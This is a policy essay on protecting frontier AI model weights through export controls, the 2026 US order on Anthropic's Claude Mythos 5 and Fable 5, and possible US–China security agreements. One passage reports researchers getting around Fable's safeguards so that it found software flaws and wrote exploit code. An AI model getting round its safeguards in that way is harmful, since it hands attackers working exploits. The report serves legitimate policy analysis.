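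BIS is discussing the requirements with the two companies and will monitor whether they comply, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). Neither the requirements nor the method of checking them is public. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute was still urging Washington to publish a clear roadmap for these exports (*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

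The missing details matter because "security" could mean several things. A condition meant to stop smuggling might require the company to count its chips and report where they are, but that would not stop a thief from copying a model running on them.

The scale of these sites makes that kind of theft easier to hide. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated the rate at which a chip used to answer questions sends out data. At that rate, the 35,000 chips at one company would send out about 680 megabytes a second, and a 2-terabyte model would equal 49 minutes of ordinary traffic. A useful condition would have to limit what leaves the machines that hold the weights and allow someone to inspect that limit.

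Security conditions are also easier to enforce when chips are delivered in stages. Suppose a host breaks its security terms soon after its first delivery. If the seller has already shipped all 35,000 chips, Washington can withhold nothing until the host wants newer ones. If the seller instead ships 5,000 at a time and inspectors visit before each shipment, the host could lose the other 30,000. Staged deliveries delay the host somewhat, but they let Washington threaten to withhold chips for as long as the host is still building.

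US chip controls now depend partly on who a foreign data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that repealed the 2025 one, deals with Chinese and other companies that rent American chips in third countries because they can't buy them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

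"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, a common type from 2022. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. The control still applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. A data centre already serving them has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

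Companies are responsible for most of the checking. Exporters and data centres have to investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect owners, and BIS has limited means to check their work. It asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026), and as of July 2026 it had not added a name to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

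The rule also puts pressure on governments. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on any country that tolerates evasion.

The rule mainly governs who uses the chips, not how well a data centre guards the models on them. But BIS could take the same approach to security by requiring a licence for chips bound for any data centre that holds frontier weights without meeting a standard such as SL3. If BIS can make a company in Malaysia check who owns its customers, it could also make the company limit its outgoing data.

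### Mythos and Fable in June 2026

The US government has gone furthest in controlling a model itself with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, both released on 9 June 2026. They shared one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something. He required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News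 Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied "until further notice".

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The letter gave no evidence for this. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

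Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a process set out in law.

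More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, from Cyber Security News. On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress sent Lutnick a dozen questions about the evidence, the legal basis and the criteria for lifting the order. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role to reduce friction.

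Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the controls on Fable.

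Mythos came back before Fable, although it had fewer safeguards. For a government worried about who was using the models, Mythos was easier to control because it had a short list of known users whom an official could approve by name, while anyone could sign up for Fable.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored them the next day. In a letter quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, Lutnick credited the company with agreeing to "proactively detect and address security risks" associated with the models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about misuse,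 and staff and computing power for joint research. It also said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. None of these commitments set a level of protection for the models' weights.

Anthropic also tested whether other models posed the same danger as Fable. Several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order kept foreign users from a capability they could already get from a Chinese company.

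Kessler told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call from Amazon. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that researchers from that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Commerce has not published an evaluation that reconciles the two accounts.

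### Did the order control weights or access?

On paper, it covered sending "the model" out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Any of these could involve a copy of the weights. For example, a cloud company would have needed permission to move a copy from Ireland to Germany.

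In practice, the order mainly affected access to models. Reddie points out that companies such as Anthropic typically run their models on American servers, so only the models' answers cross the border. Anthropic understood the order as a ban on use by foreigners, and in the later letters Commerce approved particular organisations as users.

The legal case for export controls is much stronger for a model's weights than for its answers. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that giving a foreign employee direct access to weights is probably such a release. A customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

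For years, BIS held that using software remotely through a cloud service isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions that found this, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

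Commerce's best answer is that foreign companies could use their access to distil the model, which would make that access a slow release of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, isn't subject to the deemed-export rule, although a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a model's answers a controlled release.

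Commerce lifted the order a week after the customer sued, before a court had resolved any of these legal questions. The next administration official who wants to restrict access to a model will face the same legal doubts, but a developer given 90 minutes to comply will probably do so before challenging the order.

The order did little to protect weights. It briefly kept Anthropic's foreign employees away from two models, which reduced the number of possible insider threats, but it didn't require better defences against anyone else. Export controls on weights can limit how many places hold a copy and impose conditions on those that do, but a licence requirement doesn't stop a thief, so the remaining copies still need guarding.

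### Holders who don't need American chips

The largest gap in this system is China. A Chinese developer with its own model and domestic chips has no American licence to lose, and neither does a state that steals a model and runs it on machines it already owns. Strict conditions could also push other buyers towards Chinese suppliers. When BIS withdrew the 2025 rule, it warned industry about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, which suggests it took the competition seriously.

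Supporters of chip controls can reply that the holders they most need to bind are the ones that legally receive American models. An American developer chooses where to send its weights, so a host that gives up American chips to avoid inspection may lose the model as well.

This is a good answer for models built in the United States, but Washington can't use it to secure a Chinese company's model. If such a model is equally dangerous, the two governments would have to reach some agreement. The answer also weakens if Chinese chips improve, because a host could then run a model from one country on chips from another.

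### Allies and foreign employees

Foreign governments dislike depending on decisions made in Washington. The 2025 rule offended countries that it ranked below the closest allies, and the Trump administration cited their resentment as a reason to repeal it. The administration's November 2026 rule singles out five countries, including Singapore, and lets the Commerce secretary add others.

The June order caused a different problem because it made no exception for allies. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", and Axios reported that allied countries had lost tools they used for cyber defence. The first organisations to regain Mythos were American. A foreign hospital or bank that relied on such a model for cyber defence could reasonably conclude that it needed a supplier that the US government couldn't cut off.

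Washington could reduce this resentment by setting a security level that any host could reach, with fewer conditions based on nationality. A Brazilian host that passed the same tests as an American one would then get the same treatment. This wouldn't work where Washington distrusts the host government, because good engineering can't protect a data centre from a host government that wants the weights. Washington would still have to decide those cases by country.

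Foreign employees of American developers have fewer ways to protect themselves. The June order covered Anthropic's staff on temporary work visas, whatever their jobs, and they waited two weeks for an exemption. Customers faced the same difficulty with their own staff. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to determine the nationality of people using AI.

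A control on access to the weights would affect far fewer people than a ban on foreign nationals using the model. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, 30% of them foreign nationals. The ban would stop 900 people from doing part of their work. If only 50 employees could access the weights and the same share of them were foreign, a licence requirement for that access would affect 15. The government could review 15 applications individually, and the company would be much less likely to lose researchers it couldn't replace.

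### Rules by private letter

Nobody outside the government knew in advance what would bring a model under export control, and Commerce still hasn't published criteria. Kessler told Congress that other departments didn't review the June order and didn't need to. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the bipartisan letter of 18 June, had asked whether Commerce followed the interagency and public notice process in the law on emerging technologies. That law is one of the two provisions Lutnick relied on.

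The Commerce Department has often used private letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that public rules often follow. The article calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world. It also mentions speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply chain risk in February.

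There is no proof of that motive, but secrecy makes it hard to rule out. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could approve one political party as a trusted user and not the other, or hold back a company's model while letting a competitor release its own. In Kessler's view, other developers now understand that BIS can restrict their models if they ignore the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

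The case for discretion is that new dangers can appear faster than a department can write rules. Attackers might also learn from published criteria which weaknesses worry the government most. Kessler's own defence was the broader claim that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have acted similarly. The center wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with required disclosure and access to the courts.

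The need for speed justifies letting Commerce send the first letter without notice, but not keeping the criteria secret for months afterwards. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could list them publicly in an existing holding category for newly controlled items. Congress could also make every such letter expire after 30 days unless Commerce published its reasons. Under that rule, Lutnick could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, and the order would have lasted as long as it did.

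## Could states hold each other to a common standard?

Governments would have to enforce any agreement on guarding AI models, but they are also the most likely to steal them. Only states have the resources to carry out the two strongest classes of attack in RAND's ranking. The United States and China would have to lead such an agreement. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

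President Trump visited Beijing soon afterwards, in May 2026, and the two governments discussed protecting such models together. According to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), they planned a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted by Semafor, but he did not suggest that the two states would stop trying to obtain each other's models.

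Bessent's distinction is sensible. A terrorist group with a stolen model threatens both countries, while a Chinese spy with an American model threatens only the United States, so rivals can agree to stop terrorists much more easily than to stop spying.

### Theft by terrorists and theft by rivals

Two hypothetical states, A and B, hold equally dangerous models. Good security costs a state $4 billion a year (all figures here are invented). If both states guard their models well, thefts by terrorists and criminals still cause each an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If only one does, thieves target the other, and each state loses $10 billion a year because an attacker could use the stolen model against either. If neither does, each loses $12 billion a year.

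| | B guards well | B guards badly |
|---|---|---|
| A guards well | A loses 5, B loses 5 | A loses 14, B loses 10 |
| A guards badly | A loses 10, B loses 14 | A loses 12, B loses 12 |

If A expects B to guard well, A should do the same, because cutting corners would raise its loss from 5 to 10. If A expects B to be careless, most of A's spending would be wasted, since the risk of a theft depends so heavily on the weakest holder. Neither state gains by breaking an agreement that it expects the other to keep, so the main thing they need is confidence in each other. If q is the chance that B guards well, A should guard well when

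5q + 14(1 − q) < 10q + 12(1 − q), which means q > 2/7, or about 29%

On these figures, even rough evidence about B's security could be enough. Higher costs would make agreement harder. If good security cost 10 a year instead of 4, each state would lose 11 when both guarded well, but could lose 10 by guarding poorly while the other guarded well. Both would be tempted to skimp on security, and if both did, each would lose 12. An agreement would then need penalties as well as evidence. This is a reason to start with something like SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and costs far less than SL5.

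The incentives for espionage are worse. Let a successful theft of the other side's model be worth 6 to the thief and cost the victim 8:

| | B doesn't spy | B spies |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't spy | No gain or loss | A loses 8, B gains 6 |
| A spies | A gains 6, B loses 8 | A loses 2, B loses 2 |

A and B are each better off spying, whatever the other does. So both spy and each loses 2, although neither would have lost anything if both had refrained. A promise not to spy would hold only if the expected penalty for cheating exceeded the gain. If victims discover one theft in ten, the penalty for a discovered theft would have to exceed 60, or ten times what the thief gained. A government would find it hard to make such a threat believable.

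In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its own companies. The security firm FireEye found in 2016 that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun about a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't explain all of it. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The agreement also didn't cover espionage for national security, and a government that stole a frontier model could easily claim that purpose.

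Even without a treaty, each state has reason to protect its models from rival states' spies, because it benefits directly from doing so. The same defences also stop less capable thieves, so rivalry already protects some models from terrorists. But a state has the most reason to guard models that its rival can't match. Once both states have a model that can help design a biological weapon, neither would gain much by stealing the other's, and each may guard its own less carefully. A terrorist group would still gain enormously from stealing either one. A common standard may therefore do the most good for dangerous models that are slightly behind the frontier.

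Criminals and spies are harder to separate in practice than in the tables. Some governments tolerate criminal hackers who attack only foreigners. A state that steals a model also creates another copy that terrorists could steal. An agreement could require each state to guard every copy on its territory, however it was obtained. This wouldn't force a state to admit to a theft, but a state would be unlikely to show inspectors a copy it had stolen.

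### Nuclear and financial precedents

States that remain rivals have already made several agreements to keep dangerous things from terrorists and criminals. Most of these agreements set broad duties and have weak enforcement.

| Arrangement | What it asks of states | Who checks | What happens if a state fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, as amended | Protect civilian nuclear material and facilities | States report their own laws and meet at conferences | No automatic penalty |
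| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Keep weapons of mass destruction and related materials from non-state actors | A UN committee studies states' reports | No automatic penalty |
| Advisory missions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Nothing, as they are voluntary | Foreign experts, at the state's invitation | Nothing |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Meet 40 recommendations on money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons | Assessors from other countries | Public listing, which makes banks and investors wary |

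Lackner and Kara (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that a non-state group might manage to build a crude nuclear device from public information, so access to nuclear material is generally considered the main bottleneck. The nuclear agreements rest on this view, and rival nuclear powers can therefore all benefit from better security for the material. They have a similar common interest in securing a model that could help design a biological weapon, as long as terrorists have no easier way to get the same help.

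#### The nuclear material convention

States signed the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in March 1980, and it came into force in February 1987, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026). Its protection rules applied to civilian material during international transport and were stricter for more dangerous shipments. The top category starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. Escorts must watch these shipments constantly and stay in contact with forces that can respond to an attack. An AI treaty could also have categories, but it would have to base them on what a model can do, because one stolen copy is as dangerous as a hundred.

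The convention had an obvious gap, since nuclear material spends most of its time in buildings. In July 2005, its members adopted an amendment that extended the rules to domestic use, storage and transport, and to nuclear facilities. Two-thirds of the members had to ratify it, which World Nuclear News' *Nuclear security agreement to enter into force* reports took more than a decade, and it took effect on 8 May 2016. Less than half that time passed between the launch of ChatGPT and Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos, so an AI treaty that took as long to ratify could be badly out of date before it applied.

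The amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires each country to establish an "appropriate" protection regime and share information about sabotage and credible threats of it (World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*). In 2016, 50 members of the original convention had not joined the amendment. The amendment has since grown to 138 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. The IAEA reports that Mongolia became the 138th in April 2025 and credits its own legal and technical help.

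States are willing to accept such duties, but these numbers don't measure how well they carry them out. Members held their first conference on the amended convention in 2022 and planned the next for April 2027 (Energy Jobline, 2025). Nobody inspects sites under the convention. States can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but some members have declared that they aren't bound by that clause, according to the NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit.

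The amended convention also excludes military nuclear material and what armed forces do in wartime. Russia and Ukraine had both joined the amendment when Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022. States found it easier to agree on protection from terrorists because they excluded their own forces. An AI treaty with the same exclusions would not cover models on classified military networks, such as the copy of o3 at Los Alamos.

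#### Resolution 1540 and the IAEA's advisers

The UN Security Council took a much faster route in April 2004, shortly after the exposure of a network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. Resolution 1540 bound every UN member immediately, without ratification. States must prohibit non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must maintain "appropriate effective" physical protection, border checks and export controls. As with the "adequate" cybersecurity required by the EU's AI Act, how strict these requirements are depends largely on how each government interprets the wording.

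More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have sent the resolution's committee at least one report. But the reports mostly describe laws, and the committee can't inspect sites or impose fines. The Security Council could pass a similar resolution on AI models within weeks if its five permanent members agreed. Each has a veto, so the resolution would almost certainly cover terrorists and criminals but not the permanent members' own spying.

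Since the 1990s, the IAEA has sent teams of foreign specialists to review nuclear security for governments that ask. A team reviews the country's rules, visits one or more facilities and recommends improvements in a confidential report, which the government is free to ignore. The United States hosted one of these advisory missions in 2013, and China hosted one in 2017. Both countries will therefore let foreigners examine the security of a nuclear site, at least when they choose the site and control who reads the results. AI developers might accept similar visits as a first step, but a government that wanted to hide a careless developer could show the visitors a different one.

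#### How FATF gets results without a treaty

The 40 recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) aren't legally binding. Assessors from other countries visit each jurisdiction, rate its laws and its results separately, and publish their findings. FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" and monitor its progress, and it puts the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, on a "black list". Banks elsewhere then check customers and payments from listed countries more closely.

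In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the Financial Action Task Force puts it on the grey list for weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. The United Arab Emirates was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024, and stepped up its investigations and fines to get off. American companies want to run their AI models there, so a similar list for AI security could matter to the country.

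FATF's experience also shows how far practice can lag behind the law. Its 2022 review found that 76% of assessed countries had satisfactory laws and rules, but 97% got low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. If an organisation listed jurisdictions for weak AI security, they could likewise pass new laws long before model holders improved their security. The organisation would therefore need evidence from sites and security tests as well as copies of laws.

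Powerful states are also harder to list. FATF's 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but it stayed off the grey list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not listed it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Listing could put real pressure on a country that hosts other people's models, but it probably couldn't force the United States or China to act.

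### Four proposals for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) applies the FATF approach most directly. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than individual companies or projects. To be certified, a country would have to make its own companies meet international standards. Certified countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries inputs such as specialised chips. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate.

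Certifying jurisdictions keeps international officials away from most company secrets, because they mainly judge whether the national regulator does its job. The import ban would be difficult to apply, though, because AI now helps to design, write or sell so many products that customs officers could hardly tell which ones involved it. A large uncertified economy would also retaliate. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it has much the same gap as the nuclear convention.

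*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes enforcing a common standard through access to chips alone. Each country would first regulate its own developers, with security rules that grow stricter as models become more capable. Belfield uses RAND's security levels as an example and expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies at SL4 and SL5. An International AI Agency would then check the national regimes, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar countries without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. The agreement would start with a registry of individually numbered chips, then add random audits and on-chip security features.

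Belfield argues that chips are a better point of control than nuclear equipment because fewer companies make them. The nuclear goods that supplier countries control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made large concentrations of chips less important.

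China is a difficult case for this plan. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the NVIDIA H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Although he thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", a threat to stop selling chips has little force against a buyer that orders few of them. The agreement would work better on countries that want American chips and have no chip industry of their own.

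*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies less on formal agreement. It expects rival states to keep chips and weights from terrorists because doing so serves their own interests, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It also relies on deterrence, with each state threatening to sabotage any rival project that comes close to giving the rival dominance through AI. These two parts of the strategy can conflict, because a state can threaten a project only if it can see what the project is doing. Security that kept out the most capable spies could leave each side guessing about the other's progress. This may be another reason *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends less than SL5.

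The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has drafted the most demanding agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop the development of AI that outperforms people at every mental task, which they think could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². At the price used earlier for a run of 10²⁶ operations, a run of 10²⁴ would cost only about $1.4 million. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility.

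Scher and colleagues aim their nonproliferation measures mainly at countries outside the coalition. Members would control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt its work by other means. Scher and colleagues estimate that without such enforcement, an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint American and Chinese pause would last a couple of years before someone else did.

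An agreement among states to halt the development of new models would make it more important to guard existing ones. Today a stolen model loses its edge as better ones appear. If nobody could train a better one, a model stolen at the start of the halt would stay at the frontier for as long as the halt lasted, perhaps decades. A coalition would therefore need strict security for existing weights as well as limits on training.

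The proposals also differ over when to bring in rivals. Belfield starts with American allies and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of a proposed joint project to develop frontier AI. That is easier to negotiate, but China could see an organisation it didn't help design as an attempt to contain it. Scher and colleagues put China on the governing council from the start, which makes the agreement fairer to China but much harder to reach. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

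### How could rivals check each other's security?

An inspector from a rival government who studies a building's defences also learns how to get past them, so the visit could do more harm than good. For example, if mutual inspections cut the yearly chance of a theft by terrorists by 4 percentage points but raised the chance of a theft by the rival by 2, a state should accept them only if it thinks a terrorist theft would be at least half as bad for it as a theft by its rival.

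The nuclear convention avoids this problem by checking almost nothing. It doesn't require a state to share information that would endanger its security or the protection of its nuclear material. States that wanted firmer evidence about each other's AI security could get it in several ways that reveal little sensitive information.

One option is for states to examine each other's regulators instead of the sites that hold the models. Foreign officials could check how many inspectors a regulator employs, what powers they have, and how often they find faults and order repairs, without needing to know which company had which fault. This would expose a regulator that existed only on paper, but a government determined to deceive could invent the records.

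Inspectors could get stronger evidence by concentrating on defences that still work when an enemy knows about them. Examples include shielded walls, doors that need two people to open them, and a hardware limit on outgoing data, which still holds against a spy who knows the exact figure. Inspectors should not see staff lists, software versions or unfixed flaws, because knowing these directly helps an attacker.

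Inspectors could check the limit on outgoing data without going near the weights. They could put a meter on the one cable leaving the enclave and look for other cables along the outside wall. But the host might suspect that an inspector's meter contained a listening device, and the inspectors might suspect that a meter built by the host gave false readings.

Both fears shrink if the host builds ten identical meters and the inspectors pick one at random to install on the cable, then take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has tampered with one meter, the inspectors have a 90% chance of finding it. If the host has tampered with two or more, they are certain to find at least one. This assumes that dismantling a meter reveals any tampering, which is more plausible for a simple device than for a modern AI chip.

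Arms-control engineers have worked on a similar problem. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed prototype detectors for checking secret nuclear components. Each detector measured a component behind an electronic barrier and showed inspectors only a green or red light, so they could confirm that the component contained enough plutonium without learning its design. The prototypes show that such equipment is technically possible, but the governments never put it into use, so we don't know from this example whether rivals would accept it.

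Penetration tests could give a similarly simple answer. The host country would put a dummy file on the system that normally holds the weights. A rival would choose the site from a numbered list, and testers from the host country would attack it while referees from a neutral country watched. The rival would learn only whether the testers reached the dummy file. The referees would also have to approve the plan of attack, since a team testing its own country's developer might not try hard.

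Random selection is useful even with few tests. If a country declares 30 sites and has neglected three of them, a rival that picks five has about a 43% chance of choosing at least one neglected site:

1 − (27 × 26 × 25 × 24 × 23) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) ≈ 0.43

After three years of separate draws, the chance would be about 82% if the country had repaired nothing.

None of these methods can find a copy that a state hasn't declared. A model fits on a few drives, and inspectors can't search everywhere in a country that a drive could be kept. Running a model for many users takes many chips, which are easier to find. Scher and colleagues propose looking for them through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. That could reveal an undeclared data centre but not a forgotten backup, which may be the easiest copy to steal.

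Scher and colleagues' plan also shows how checks on training could weaken security. Inspectors would initially have continuing physical access to the chips, to be sure that nobody was training a forbidden model. Commercial chips resist physical attack poorly, so each inspector would be a possible insider threat. The plan calls for replacing most of this access with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. Until those exist, a country would have to weigh the risk of a rival training in secret against the risk of letting in that rival's inspectors.

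### Where the talks stand in December 2026

American and Chinese officials have made more progress on talking about AI than on securing it. On 20 September, ahead of Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought other countries might follow the precedent (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The proposal left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), so, unlike Belfield's plan, it did not offer chips in return for better security.

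During the visit, the two leaders agreed to set up the incident channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the passages from each government announcing this. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither passage mentions model weights or theft, or defines an incident.

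That definition would matter a great deal after a theft. If a developer found that someone had copied its most dangerous model, its government could use the channel to warn the other government to watch for the thieves. Under the nuclear convention, members should likewise notify the other countries concerned of a theft as soon as possible. But a government that didn't know who had taken the model might be warning the thief. The reason to call would be strongest when the evidence pointed to criminals, for example because the weights were for sale.

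In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

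When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main result on AI concerned weapons. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement, but also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

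The dialogue may be running late. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would take place in November, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House had promised the dialogue would meet by then. As of 5 December, neither government seems to have announced that a formal session took place. The leaders are due to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

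American senators disagree about whether such talks are wise. James Lankford, a Republican, supports them as a way to reach some kind of international agreement, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, is open to the idea but wants details. Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China could be trusted and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. His worry would be justified if officials exchanged detailed security plans or gave each other access to unreleased models, but it applies much less to a dialogue about incident warnings and minimum standards. Companies can also decide for themselves what to withhold. Semafor mentions that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos.

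In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted after the May summit called the promise of the new channels uncertain, and little since then has settled the question. China's many open-weight models are a further difficulty, because the United States would gain little from an agreement that required Chinese companies to guard dangerous models but let them publish the same models later.

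Other countries have mostly had to choose between forums. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a July conference in Shanghai. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member but covers only non-military AI and can't bind anyone. None of these forums has produced a security standard for model weights.

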